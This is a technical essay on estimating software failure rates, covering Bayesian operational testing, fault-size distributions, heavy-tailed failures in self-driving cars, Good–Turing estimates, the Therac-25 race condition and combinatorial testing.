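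Such a machine can sometimes try every possible input. Ashmore's example is a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. It has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible inputs, and 32 cores could test them all in under four hours. If a program shuts equipment down under a limited set of conditions, testers might also be able to try every input that should trigger the shutdown.

He wants a number, even a rough one, because engineers otherwise have to make one up. A fault tree is a diagram that combines the failure probabilities of components to find the probability that a whole system fails. In his example, the system fails if component C fails, or if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and the backup with probability 10⁻². Some analysts give software an absurdly low failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look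 like the only part worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, it and its backup both fail with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times that of C, and engineers should improve those two first.

For software that runs continuously, the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore calls barely plausible. The tests must also match the operational profile, and the testers need an automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones. His analysis excludes mistaken requirements and interactions between software and people, both of which often contribute to emergent failures.

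Exhaustive testing is even harder when a system stores past inputs. The A330's filter compared three angles every 40 milliseconds and could hold an old value for 1.2 seconds, or 30 comparisons. Even if each angle were only an 8-bit number, 30 sets of three would have 2⁷²⁰ possible combinations, a number with 217 digits. The systematic check the ATSB had in mind would still have been possible, but it is an analysis of the design and does not produce a failure rate.

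### Taking earlier evidence into account

Bayesian statistics can take account of what engineers learned before the test, which the failure-free formula leaves out. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. Together these probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor updates them with the test results. But nobody can justify a prior detailed enough to cover every possible rate. When a test produces few or no failures, the updated probabilities depend heavily on the prior, so an arbitrary choice of prior can make a system look safe.

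*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favorable result.

For a test without failures, this worst-case prior contains only two rates. One is the goal itself, ε, with the assessor's prior confidence θ as its probability. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, goes to a rate just above the limit p that the assessor wants to claim, since a car barely over the limit is the hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After n failure-free miles, the odds that the car is within the limit are:

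θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

Zhao and colleagues set p at Kalra and Paddock's human death rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and ε at a hundredth of that. Prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the claim needs 95%, or 19 to 1. The test therefore has to raise the odds by a factor of 19 ÷ 9:

n = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Zhao and colleagues also give the figure for 10% prior confidence, and the other two rows below come from the same formula.

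| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 50% prior confidence needs almost the same distance as Kalra and Paddock calculated, and one who starts with 95% needs no road test. The saving comes entirely from the prior, so before the car has driven on public roads, the assessor has to justify 90% confidence that it will cause no more than about one death in 9 billion miles.

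Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulation and from checking a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car without relying on machine learning. The starting figure should reflect the fraction of similar systems that, having passed similar checks, turned out to be free of safety faults after long operation. For cars, this is the weakest part of the argument. Littlewood found surprisingly little data on how reliable software built with a given process is in service, and such data would describe only the average product. Earlier fleets of cars would have had to drive many billions of miles to confirm that they had met a goal of one death in 9 billion miles.

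Even with a strong prior, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that a car is safer than the engineering goal without further evidence. By the same method, one death raises the required mileage from 69 million to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million under the ordinary formula with one failure. The increase is so large because the worst-case prior now allows that a car meeting the goal would almost never kill anyone, which makes a death strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

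The method can also quantify Chambers's objection about changes. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the developer then updates it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. With 99% confidence, the new version needs another 19 million miles. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the original needed, because 80% confidence that the update did no harm is a weaker starting point than 90% confidence in the goal.

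These calculations treat each mile as independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops that assumption and accounts for how confident the assessor is that a failure on one run makes failure on the next more or less likely.

### Achieving a low failure rate and demonstrating it

These limits concern what a manufacturer can show before release, and it can still build a very reliable system. Littlewood cites recent civil aircraft whose service records bore out engineers' earlier claims, but he also cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers were no less competent. In the exchange with Jones, Strigini made a similar point about the regulator. The FAA can see that most large airliners had low accident rates, but when it certifies a new type, it has to decide whether that type will be an exception.

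A demonstration can take longer than the service life of many products. The A330 and A340's record of one pitch-down in 28 million flight hours was within the certification limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. With one failure, though, the most that this record can support at 95% confidence is a rate below:

4.7 ÷ 28,000,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The flight-control system probably met its target, but the fleet's 28 million flight hours were too few to show this statistically, and all of them came after Airbus certified the design.

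## Why do new kinds of failure keep appearing as use grows?

The calculations so far dealt with one fault, or with a single failure rate for a whole system. A real system contains many faults, and some cause failures thousands of times more often than others. As the fleet's exposure grows, the common faults cause failures first, followed by rarer and rarer ones, so new kinds of failure keep appearing.

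### Faults of very different sizes

The classic data on this come from IBM. In 1984, Adams analyzed a large database of problem reports from large IBM systems and estimated how often each fault would cause a failure on one installation if nobody repaired it. Littlewood reproduces the results for nine products, with the faults sorted into eight classes by their mean time to occurrence. The first product looked like this:

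| Mean time to occurrence on one installation | Share of faults | Share of failures before any repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 months (5,000 years) | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 19,000 months | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 6,000 months | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 1,900 months | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 600 months | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 190 months | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 60 months | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, because a fault's failure rate is 1 divided by its mean time to occurrence. The most frequent 1.9% of the faults caused about two-thirds of the failures, and the rarest 63% caused 2.4%. The other products were similar, with 31% to 34% of their faults in the rarest class.

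A customer with one installation would wait 5,000 years on average to meet a particular fault from the rarest class. A fleet of 10,000 installations would meet it after:

60,000 months ÷ 10,000 = 6 months

If the product had 100 faults, about 34 would be in this class, and together they would cause a failure in the fleet about every five days.

Adams's data are more than 40 years old and describe large computer systems, so the exact shares may not apply to cars or infusion pumps. The scale also ends at the rarest class, so the table can't show whether some faults were rarer still.

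### Why each repair buys less

Frequent faults tend to show themselves first during testing, so engineers repair those and leave the rare ones behind. Take a program with 100 faults in the proportions above, and suppose that engineers repair each fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure:

| Total exposure, in installation-months | Faults found and repaired | Failure rate, as a share of the original |
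|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 51 | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 93 | 0.13% |

The first four repairs remove about two-thirds of the failure rate, while the 34 repairs between the second and third rows remove less than a tenth of it and require far more exposure.

Suppose the manufacturer stops testing after 1,000 installation-months and sells 10,000 copies. Each customer's program is nine times more reliable than the one the testers started with and fails about once in nine years. But 83 faults remain, and about 36 of them cause failures somewhere in the fleet in its first month, twice as many as testing revealed.

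Real repairs to the command and control system that Littlewood analyzed show the same decline. Between the 40th failure and the 50th, about an hour of running time passed and the estimated failure rate fell by 2.9 failures an hour. Between the 120th and the 130th, five hours passed and the rate fell by only 0.6. Later repairs lowered the rate by less, and engineers waited longer for the failures that prompted them, because a more reliable program fails less often.

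Littlewood's second example is a system in operational use whose failure rate fell steeply and then began to flatten at about one failure per 100 hours. He could not tell whether the rate would eventually approach zero. It might instead have leveled off once repairs introduced new faults as fast as they removed old ones.

### A limit on what remains

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a way to limit the remaining failure rate without extrapolating a trend. Consider a fault with failure rate λ that engineers will repair the first time it causes a failure. The chance that it survives t hours of use is e^(−λt), and if it survives, it still causes failures at rate λ. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is therefore:

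λ × e^(−λt)

A frequent fault contributes little because engineers have almost certainly found it. A very rare one also contributes little, because it hardly ever causes a failure. After 1 million hours, the worst faults are those in between:

| Failure rate of the fault, per hour | Chance that it is still there | Expected contribution, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.005% | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 37% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
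| 10⁻⁷ | 90% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99% | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ |

To find the exact maximum, set the derivative with respect to λ, which is e^(−λt) × (1 − λt), equal to zero. This gives λ = 1/t, and putting that back into the formula gives a contribution of 1/(et). No fault can contribute more than this on average, whatever its rate, so N faults together can contribute at most:

N ÷ (et)

For 100 faults and 1 million hours, the limit is:

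100 ÷ (2.718 × 1,000,000) ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is one failure in about 27,000 hours. In the fleet described earlier, with 10,000 units each running for 3,000 hours a year, this limit would allow about three failures a day at first. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 368 million hours, or more than 12 years of the fleet's operation.

The formula needs only the number of faults at the start, which engineers can estimate, for example, from the size of the program. It is pessimistic because the failure rate reaches the limit only if all N faults have a rate of 1/t. For the program with Adams's proportions, the limit is about four times the calculated failure rate after 1,000 installation-months and about twice the calculated rate after 10,000.

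Bishop and Bloomfield assume that repairing one fault doesn't change the failure rates of the others, that the system's use stays the same, and that every failure leads immediately to a correct repair. They also work out what happens when these assumptions fail. If each fault has to cause d failures before anyone repairs it, the limit becomes Nd ÷ (et). In the earlier reporting example, the manufacturer recognized a fault after 15 failures on average, which would raise the limit to one failure in about 1,800 hours. A fault introduced by a bad repair has its own limit, calculated from the date of that repair. Faults that only a new kind of use can trigger behave in much the same way, because the earlier hours of use couldn't have revealed them.

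The second kind of disturbance appeared in field data from the Tropico-R, a telephone switch designed in Brazil. The analysis used an assumed total of 175 faults, 50% more than the known number. The mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the required minimum, but it also fell after long service, apparently because newly installed switches had different configurations or patterns of use.

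### The heavy-tail ceiling

The limit is of little use when N is huge. Bishop and Bloomfield note that if a program had infinitely many faults, each infinitely rare, repairs would not change its failure rate. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has argued that such cars may be close to this case. Very many rare situations in their surroundings may together make up a substantial share of the risk, a pattern known as a heavy tail.

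In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two cases in which a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. The first case has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles, and the second has 100,000, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. He asks what a billion miles of testing would achieve if the developer repaired every surprise it revealed. The second row below gives his answers, and the other rows follow from the same survival formula.

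| Miles driven | Short tail: kinds repaired, out of 100 | Short tail: miles between surprises afterwards | Heavy tail: kinds repaired, out of 100,000 | Heavy tail: miles between surprises afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 63 | 2.7 million | 100 | 1.001 million |
| 1 billion | 100 | Probably none left | 995 | 1.01 million |
| 10 billion | 100 | Probably none left | 9,516 | 1.1 million |
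| 100 billion | 100 | Probably none left | 63,212 | 2.7 million |

After a billion miles, the developer in the heavy-tailed case has made ten times as many repairs and improved the car by 1%. Nearly every surprise is still of a new kind, so a fleet that drives twice as far will meet about twice as many new kinds. Koopman calls this barrier the heavy-tail ceiling. He concludes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that a "drive/fail/fix" process may never make such cars acceptably safe, and that they will also need a way to detect when they meet something unfamiliar. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) make the same objection to "fly-fix-fly", the practice of flying an aircraft until something fails, then repairing it and flying again.

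The numbers in the example are invented, and Koopman's own slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". One reason to expect a heavy tail is that the features of a situation can combine in many ways. Twenty features of a road scene, each present or absent, can occur in more than a million combinations. The online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that rare problems therefore differ from one another, so fixing one leaves the rest.

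But most combinations of conditions need no special treatment. An icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian may rarely occur together, but a car that can handle each one may also handle all four at once. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, from the same paper by Koopman, Kane and Black, counts a combination as an edge case only if it is rare and produces a new, emergent effect in the system. The number of possible scenes is therefore a poor guide to the number of kinds of failure.

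Another objection, from a commenter on the online essay, is that a real tail must end somewhere. An insurer can't lose more than the value of everything it covers. The list of surprises in Koopman's second case also ends, at 100,000, yet after 100 billion miles of driving and repairs the car is still less than three times better. The end of the list matters to a manufacturer only if its fleet will drive enough miles to reach it.

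Repairs can also increase the share of failures that come from individually very rare faults. In the program with Adams's proportions, the two rarest classes of fault cause 2.4% of failures before any repairs and about 70% after 10,000 installation-months, though the total failure rate is far lower by then.

### When retraining does not work

All of these calculations assume that engineers can fix a failure once they have seen it. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman questioned this assumption for cars that rely on machine learning. Developers normally respond to a mishandled situation by adding examples of it to the training data, but he warned that this may not work. He cited a news report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

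He suspects that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which engineers train the driving system as a whole instead of designing each stage separately. This can make it hard to work out what data would remove a particular unwanted behavior. He presents this explanation as speculation, and we can't tell from one case how common the problem is.

If each attempted repair has an independent chance r of working, a fault survives t hours with probability e^(−rλt), and the earlier limit becomes N ÷ (ert). If half of the attempts work, the limit doubles. A fault that no retraining can cure keeps causing failures at its full rate, so the limit no longer applies.

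A failure that resists retraining is not always rare. In the 2019 paper, an edge case was a rare situation that needed specific attention from designers. Koopman's 2026 essay uses the term for anything missing from or under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. A common situation that the developer left out of the training data is a different problem from a heavy tail of rare ones, because a fleet will meet it repeatedly.

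### Estimating the chance that the next failure is new

A record of failures contains information about kinds that haven't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the kinds that have occurred exactly once. If there are n failures on record, and s kinds have occurred once each, then:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ s ÷ n

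If one of the n failures is removed from the list at random, its kind is missing from the rest only if that kind occurred exactly once. This is true of s of the n failures, so the chance that the removed failure is new compared with the other n − 1 is s ÷ n. The next failure will have n earlier ones to match instead of n − 1, so s ÷ n slightly overestimates, on average, the chance that it will be of a new kind.

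Suppose that Koopman's two cars each drive 100 million miles without repairs and meet 100 surprises. A typical record in the short-tailed case would contain 63 kinds, of which 37 occurred once, 18 twice, six three times, one four times and one five times. Dividing the 37 kinds seen once by the 100 surprises gives a chance of about 37% that the next surprise is new. In the heavy-tailed case, there is a 95% chance that all 100 surprises are different, and if they are, the same calculation gives 100%. Although the cars have had the same number of surprises, we can already distinguish them by their repeats after a tenth of Koopman's billion miles.

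The related Good–Toulmin estimate, described in *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), predicts how many new kinds will appear in a larger sample. To predict the effect of doubling the record, take the number of kinds seen once, subtract the number seen twice, add the number seen three times, and so on:

37 − 18 + 6 − 1 + 1 = 25

The estimate for the short-tailed fleet is about 25 new kinds of failure in its next 100 million miles, close to the true average of 23. The same calculation for the heavy-tailed fleet gives 100.

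Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose Good–Turing as a basis for deciding when to release software after user trials. The method estimates the chance that the next report will reveal a new defect. They tested it on simulated populations, including one with 20 equally common defects. With 25 reports from that population, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%. They call the estimate an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In 47% of those samples, it was lower than the true chance.

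Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the same formula to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test. If each input has a 1% chance of revealing something new, the fuzzer can expect to need about 100 more inputs to find it. But a fault that is rare for the fuzzer may be common for users, and vice versa, so the reports must come from users.

An ordinary bug list is unsuitable because it usually has one entry per bug, however many users encountered it. Similarly, if engineers fix every kind of failure after its first occurrence, each kind appears only once in the record, and s ÷ n is 100% for both of Koopman's cars. The record has to include repeats, either from before the repair or from later occasions when the same trigger arises and the repaired system handles it.

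Repairs can also expose failures that could not have appeared in earlier reports. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a bug to a closed door, because users whose software stops there never reach the bugs behind it. Their estimate covers only the version that produced the reports, so engineers have to recalculate it after fixing the bug.

The result also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) used recordings from two people wearing motion sensors to measure how much of a system's operation falls in situations with too little data. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 situations. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44, adding the intensity of movement made 78, and the share with too little data rose each time. Similarly, an analyst who describes failures in enough detail can make each one unique and get an estimate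 of 100%.

In practice, engineers can treat two failures as the same kind if one repair would fix both. This works reasonably well for ordinary code, but with a neural network, they may not know which failures retraining will fix until they try it.

### What fleet data would show

If a developer repairs failures as they occur, the clearest sign of whether a fleet's failures are short-tailed or heavy-tailed is how often new kinds appear per mile or per hour. For Koopman's short-tailed car, this rate falls from one per million miles at the start to about one per 2.7 million after 100 million miles, and one per 20 million after 300 million. For the heavy-tailed car, it hardly changes. A graph of the total number of kinds against miles driven would flatten for the short-tailed car and stay nearly straight for the heavy-tailed one.

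*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a blog post on measuring the safety of self-driving cars, recommends tracking this rate before deciding to deploy. It separates surprises, which reveal a gap in what the designers knew or required, from ordinary mistakes in carrying out the design. Debugging can reduce the total number of failures while surprises remain as frequent as before. A rising rate of surprises is harder to interpret, because the software may have become worse or its surroundings may have changed.

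Growth can make a short tail of failure types look heavy. If a company keeps adding cities, new kinds of failure may keep appearing because the places are new, even if each city has only a few kinds. Analysts can check for this by tracking the original cities separately and counting exposure from the same starting date.

Failures that arrive together can have the opposite effect. Koopman, Kane and Black list events that affect many cars at once, such as clock changes, blizzards and Halloween costumes. Suppose a heavy-tailed fleet has recorded 100 different surprises, and then 40 of its cars fail in the same way in one blizzard. The Good–Turing estimate drops from 100% to 100 ÷ 140, or 71%, although the blizzard failures provide no information about the other kinds. Counting the blizzard as one event avoids this drop.

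None of these methods works with only a handful of failures. The A330's record contains a single pitch-down, so the Good–Turing estimate is 1 ÷ 1, or 100%, which is meaningless. A safe system may never have enough serious accidents to analyze. The blog post therefore recommends investigating near misses and harmless odd behavior, which are far more common. The brief spikes that Airbus already knew about on many A330 flights were such events.

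## How do different operators and environments bring out hidden faults?

The calculations so far used a fixed failure rate for each fault, but that rate holds only while people use the system in the same way and under the same conditions. When either changes, a fault that was harmless for years can start causing failures, even in a small fleet.

### A fault has no failure rate of its own

Bishop and Bloomfield define a fault's failure rate by the inputs that trigger it. If Dᵢ is the set of inputs that trigger fault i, and P(j) is the probability per hour that input j arrives, then:

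λᵢ = the sum of P(j) over every input j in Dᵢ

The fault determines which inputs trigger a failure, and the operational profile determines how often those inputs arrive. Suppose two inputs trigger a fault in an infusion pump. In the average hospital, one arrives every 10 million hours and the other every 40 million, so the failure rate is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. In a hospital where a local procedure produces the first input every 1,000 hours, the rate is about 10⁻³ per hour, which is 8,000 times higher with identical software. The fault sizes that Adams estimated at IBM likewise depended on the mix of work that IBM's customers did.

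### Testing in proportion to use

If the profile determines the failure rate, a test can measure the rate only by reproducing the profile. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, helped turn this idea into a method. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Agree with customers on what counts as a failure and on an acceptable failure rate.
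2. List the inputs that the software will receive and how often each will occur, if necessary by studying how people use existing systems.
3. Choose test cases at random in those proportions, and record the running time between failures.
4. Continue until a statistical model shows, with the chosen confidence, that the failure rate is low enough.
5. After release, compare the failure rate in the field with the one measured in testing.

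In one worked example, a program had failed 98 times in about 11 hours of processor time while engineers repaired it. The model gave 95% confidence that the program now failed no more than 1.5 times an hour, and the same confidence that it would reach the target of 0.05 failures an hour within about 10 more hours of testing.

Musa and Ackerman suggest building usage meters into the product so that customers can report their usage with each failure. Without a meter, the manufacturer knows how many failures occurred but not how much customers used the product.

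The method has two weaknesses for rare failures. A program of 1,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of including an operation that makes up one use in 10,000. More seriously, the resulting figure applies only to the profile that produced it. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) insist in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that future inputs must have the same distribution as those in the record, not just a similar one.

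### A habit that one operator in a hundred has

A profile for a whole fleet is also an average over operators, who may differ greatly from one another. Suppose that a fault causes failures at 10⁻⁸ per hour under the test profile. One operator in 100 has a particular habit, such as pressing two buttons in quick succession, and in their hands the rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour. The fleet's average rate is:

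0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is about 100 times what the tests implied. In the earlier fleet of 10,000 units, each running for 3,000 hours a year, the test profile predicts about one failure every three years. The fleet actually has 30 a year, and the 100 operators with the habit have 99% of them. Each of those operators has a 26% chance of a failure within a year.

A manufacturer that recruits 50 test users at random has the following chance of including at least one with the habit:

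1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

It would need 299 users to raise this to 95%. The table shows how the failures and the chance of including such a user depend on how common the habit is.

| Share of operators with the habit | Average failure rate per hour | Failures per year in the fleet | Chance that a panel of 50 includes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.6 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 | 5% |
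| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 39% |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 300 | 99.5% |

A test that includes such a user can still miss the failure. If the 50 users share 100,000 hours of testing, a user with the habit has only an 18% chance of a failure in their 2,000 hours. Since the test may also include no such user, its overall chance of showing the failure is about 9%. Spreading the same hours over 299 users would hardly change that. But if all 50 users had the habit, the manufacturer could expect about ten failures in the same hours. Recruiting users with the habit therefore helps far more than recruiting more users, although the manufacturer has to suspect the habit first.

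When an operator's habit triggers a failure, the problem is easy to mistake for a defective unit because one customer keeps having trouble and the others have none. Replacing the unit will stop the failure if the unit was defective, but the failure will recur in the replacement if the habit caused it.

Some habits take months to form, so a panel of new users may not include anyone who has them. A radiation therapy machine of the 1980s had a fault that this kind of habit exposed.

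### The Therac-25 accidents at Tyler

The Therac-25 was a software-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. Eleven were installed in the United States and Canada, according to a lecture by Feitelson. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six known accidents involving massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The two best understood happened at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, where the machine had already treated more than 500 patients in two years.

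On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" while entering a prescription for electron treatment. This was a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered far less than the prescribed dose. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the same thing happened.

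The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in under a second, in an area about a centimeter across. He died five months later. Two engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The center began using it again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received an overdose that killed him within three weeks.

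The center's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to repeat what she had done. They found that the malfunction depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager had to practice before he could type quickly enough to produce it at will. An AECL engineer reported the next day that he could not reproduce it, and succeeded only after Hager told him to type faster.

Exposure alone poorly explains this timing. If the failure had continued at a rate of about one every two years, the chance of another within five days of the machine's return would have been under 1%. A change in how the operator used the machine is a more likely explanation. Leveson and Turner report that her typing had become more efficient with experience, which made the trigger more frequent even though the software had not changed.

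### How fast editing defeated the software

The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on the order in which tasks running at the same time reach shared data. Leveson and Turner reconstruct it from AECL's description, which they say leaves some questions unanswered. The main steps were:

1. The operator entered X-ray mode by mistake. The keyboard task stored the mode and energy in a shared variable of two bytes.
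2. The data-entry routine used one byte to look up the machine settings for X-rays. It then called a routine that set several bending magnets in turn, which took about 8 seconds.
3. A timing routine ran once for each magnet and checked for edits, but only while a particular flag was on. It turned this flag off at the end of its first run, so it ignored any edits made after that.
4. The operator had already reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. She moved back up, changed the mode to electrons and returned to the command line, all within the 8 seconds. The screen and the shared variable now both showed electron mode.
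5. Another task used the second byte to move the machine's turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The data-entry routine finished setting the magnets and checked whether the operator had completed the prescription. Another flag showed that she had, so the program moved on without reading the mode again.

The machine's turntable was now in the electron position, but other settings had been chosen for X-rays, which require a much more intense beam. The software appears to have had no check for this mismatch.

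AECL changed the timing so that the first flag stayed on until all the magnets were set. The second flag had a related fault: it recorded that the cursor had reached the command line, but not whether it was still there. AECL corrected this by adding a variable that showed when the operator was still editing.

These faults could have been found without two years of treatments. *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, explains that the software let several tasks use the same memory with no real synchronization. An engineer reviewing the design could have asked what would happen if the operator changed a value while another task was using it. AECL also had a warning. Its quality control manager testified that a "cursor up" problem had appeared at two clinics in early 1985 and again that summer, and that AECL thought it had fixed the problem both times. Leveson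 and Turner could not determine whether the "cursor up" problem was related to the Tyler accidents.

The delay in recognition described earlier also hindered the investigation of the accidents. Hager said that AECL staff told him after the first accident that they knew of no other overexposures, although an accident had occurred at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months before. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, dismissed the possibility of an overdose there partly because AECL had claimed that recent modifications had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude".

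### The same fault in the hands of students

The Therac-20, an older machine, contained the same software error. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students arrived, then stopped tripping for months. Frank Borger, the physicist there, had heard about the Tyler accidents. He found that the students made many kinds of mistakes and edited the settings in unusual ways, and that certain editing sequences blew the fuses.

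An experienced operator at Tyler triggered the fault by correcting a mistake quickly, while beginners in Chicago triggered it by making unusual corrections. Testing with moderately experienced users could have missed both behaviors. Failures also changed from one class to the next while the machine and its software stayed the same, which shows how much the operational profile matters.

The consequences differed because the Therac-20 had independent hardware circuits that prevented the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner report that AECL later gave the Therac-25 a comparable protection, a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. Such a circuit can work whichever operator, habit or software fault produces the excess radiation, so its designers do not have to predict the trigger.

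The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come instead from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled environmental conditions.

### How many conditions have to coincide

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and elsewhere have counted how many conditions combined to cause recorded failures. The number matters because testers would have little hope of deliberately producing rare failures that required dozens of conditions at once. A two-condition failure might occur when a microwave oven's power is set to high and its timer to 20 minutes, but not with either setting alone.

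*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) collects results for six kinds of software. Each row shows the percentage of failures that needed at most the given number of conditions to occur.

| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
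| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in these studies needed more than six conditions. The collision-avoidance figures come from errors that researchers inserted, and the others from errors that occurred naturally.

The medical figures are the most relevant here because they describe devices already in use. They come from 15 years of recalls, but Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) explain in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices contained enough information to count the conditions. Those 109 may overrepresent simple failures, because a failure with one or two conditions is easier to reproduce and describe than one with five.

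The medical failures required fewer conditions than those in the browser, server and database, which were still under development. The researchers had expected the reverse, since testing should remove the simple faults before release. They concluded that we can't safely assume failures in the field always come from rare combinations. On this evidence, testers could have found many of the faults in the recalled devices with a few well-chosen settings. However, 38% of the failures in the network security products, which were also in use, needed three or more conditions.

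A failure that requires only a few conditions can still be rare. The Ariane 5 rocket failure can be counted as requiring only one, a horizontal velocity higher than that of its predecessor, Ariane 4. No number of earlier flights could have revealed the problem, because none reached that velocity.

### What testing pairs and triples covers

If a failure needs at most two conditions, testers can find it by trying every pair of settings, which takes far fewer tests than trying every complete combination. Take a device with three switches:

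| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

The four tests cover half of the eight possible combinations of three switches. They include all four combinations of any two switches, but no test has all three switches on, so they would miss a failure that occurs only then.

The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of settings. According to Kuhn and colleagues, 13 tests can cover every combination of any three out of ten on/off settings, while testing every complete combination would take 1,024. A device with 20 settings of ten values each has 10²⁰ complete combinations, yet 180 tests can cover every combination of any two settings. Any three settings have 1,000 combinations, so those 180 tests can cover at most 18% of them, and at most 1.8% for any four. Covering every combination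 of any four would take roughly 20,000 tests, which is feasible if a computer can run them and check the results.

In the six studies, testing all pairs would have missed 3% to 47% of the failures, and testing all triples would have missed 1% to 26%. These figures assume the testers include the right values of each setting. For a continuous quantity such as a flow rate, they have to choose a few representative values, so they can miss a fault that appears only in a narrow range between those values.

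*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports much weaker results for train-control software. Tests of all pairs of settings detected an average of 52% of deliberately inserted faults, tests of all triples 57%, and tests of all combinations of four 60%. Inserted faults may not resemble real ones, but the small gain at each step suggests that the undetected faults depended on something other than a fifth or sixth setting. The paper proposes accounting for the system's internal state and timing. Kuhn and colleagues had warned in 2004 that the method might be less effective for real-time software that depends on sequences of events.

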